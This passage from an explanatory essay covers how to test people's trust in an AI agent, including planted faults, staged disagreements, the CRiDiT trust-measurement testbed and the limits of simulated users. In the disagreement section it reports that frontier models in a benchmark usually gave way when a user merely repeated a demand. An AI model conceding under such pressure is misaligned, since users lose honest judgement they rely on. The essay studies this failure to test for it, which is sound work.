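Testers need many faulty results to measure how often people accept them. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 40 to 25 per cent, they would need about 150 faulty results in each group, assuming that people's decisions are independent. If the agent is wrong once in 20 times, each group would need about 3,000 results in total. Testers therefore usually have to plant faults. But people who keep finding faults may start to check more carefully than they would at work, so it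 helps to keep planted faults rare or run a longer study.

Testers still need questionnaires to measure trust as an attitude. They could ask separately about the agent's competence and honesty, and about trust in the current result as well as in the agent in general.

### Testing disagreements and following people over time

The person and the agent may never disagree during ordinary tasks, so testers should also create disagreements, with the agent right in some and wrong in others. To tell whether the person changed their mind, testers should ask for the person's answer before showing the agent's.

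Testers should compare how often people adopt the agent's answer in disagreements where it is right and in those where it is wrong. If the rates are 80 and 70 per cent, the agent is persuasive, but people barely distinguish its good advice from its bad advice. Testers should also compare how often the agent gives way when the person is right and when the person is wrong. In some test cases, the simulated or real user should only repeat a demand, since the frontier models in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark usually conceded under that kind of pressure.

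Disagreements about preferences and authority need different scoring because they have no correct answer. Testers can instead check whether the agent carries out the person's decision without changing its own estimate of the risk.

A single session can't show whether people learn when to rely on an agent. Mirsky and colleagues recommend following people over time and measuring how much correcting the agent needs, whether it remembers the corrections, how well person and agent recover from misunderstandings, and whether people keep their own skills. For example, the office manager might get excellent itineraries for a year but lose the ability to spot a bad cancellation clause.

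Updates to the agent can also make what the manager has learned out of date. *Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay on groups of people and computer agents, describes how new data can make a system more accurate overall but less accurate for some individuals, who may then trust it less. The manager may have learned to check cancellation terms carefully and fares only briefly. If an update improves the agent's reading of the terms but makes its fares less reliable, she will be giving more attention to the wrong part. Testers should therefore measure acceptance again after each major update and not assume that an update that raises the average score has helped everyone.

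### CRiDiT, a system that measures trust during a task

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a testbed that tries to detect and correct misplaced trust while someone is working. It continually estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how trustworthy the AI is (M) and how much the person trusts it (H). If H exceeds M by more than a set threshold, the system classifies this as overtrust. If M exceeds H by more than the same threshold, it classifies this as too little trust. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring tasks.

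To calculate M, the system divides belief into three parts: belief that the AI is trustworthy, belief that it isn't, and an undecided part. M is the first part plus half of the undecided part. At the start, the parts were 0.85, 0 and 0.15, so M was 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925. Ding and colleagues chose these values to match the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. During the task, an observer entered further evidence by hand. A questionnaire gave H its starting value. After that, H depended mainly on whether the person accepted each answer (about 85 per cent of the weight), and otherwise on the person's ratings of qualities such as reliability.

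Fifteen people used the system, five each for hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their sessions produced 144 recorded steps. They knew they were using a chatbot built on a general-purpose language model, but didn't know that a researcher sometimes altered their prompts to add a flaw, a correction or an explanation. When the system detected overtrust, it displayed a warning to verify the answer carefully.

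One participant without legal experience started with an H of 0.658, so the system recorded too little trust before the person had seen any answers. Later, a planted flaw cut M to 0.492 while H stayed at 0.876, a gap of 0.384. H fell to 0.650 on the next step. Some of the apparent overtrust was due to timing, because the system lowered M before the participant saw the flawed answer and could update H only after they rated it.

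Across all sessions, H didn't change after 16 of the 25 planted flaws. When the warning appeared without any change to the prompt, H also stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases of overtrust. This supports the view that a general reminder to be careful is a weak safeguard.

Corrections seemed to work much better, since they narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust in which the researchers used them. But they did so by raising M. The person's estimated trust also rose in three of the six cases, so the person did not necessarily become more careful. Extra explanations raised H in three of four cases of overtrust and narrowed the gap in only one.

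Ding and colleagues identify three faults in their design. M began with a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task, and the stricter thresholds didn't make the system respond more readily to higher risks. The system also used explanations to address overtrust, although corrections narrowed the gap more reliably. They conclude that a future version should work directly from the evidence instead of comparing two summary scores.

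Another reason to avoid relying on the gap is that it doesn't measure whether the manager accepts the right results. If an agent is right 70 per cent of the time and she accepts 70 per cent of its results at random, the two numbers match, but she is as likely to accept a faulty result as a good one. H also depends so heavily on acceptance that it measures reliance more than trust.

Ding and colleagues built the system to find out where a plausible design goes wrong. The study did that well, because the problems with timing and starting values would have been easy to miss without testing the system. With 15 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show whether such a system improves anyone's judgement, and that wasn't its aim.

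### What simulated users can and cannot test

Developers could run most tests of the agent's own behaviour with a language model playing the manager. A simulated manager can repeat the same objection 150 times, and nobody loses money if the agent books the wrong rooms. This makes simulation good for finding rare failures and comparing versions of an agent under the same conditions.

Simulation is much less useful for testing trust. If developers program a simulated manager to approve one request in ten without reading it, the result will reflect their guess about how people behave. Mirsky and colleagues conclude that simulated partners can help explore conditions and find failures, but can't replace evidence from people about learning, trust or autonomy.

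Laboratory testbeds fall in between. *Multi-Agent Systems* describes several for studying negotiation between people and software. Colored Trails, for example, is a family of games for studying how people make decisions, and IAGO is a web-based system for bargaining between two parties. These testbeds let researchers observe real people without the practical and ethical difficulties of an experiment at work, but the stakes are usually lower than for someone spending her department's money.

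The essay argues that testing should involve the full range of people who will work with an agent, and that designers should also consult those its actions could affect. For the offsite, these people would include the manager who types the requests, the finance clerk who receives the appeals, and the colleague who needs step-free access.

A sensible order would be to test the agent with simulated users, fix the failures they expose, and then have people use it in a laboratory, with mistakes planted in its work. A few teams could then use it for real trips, with a low spending limit and a person checking every non-refundable payment. The company could raise the limit once it had seen how often the teams caught the agent's mistakes before the checker did.
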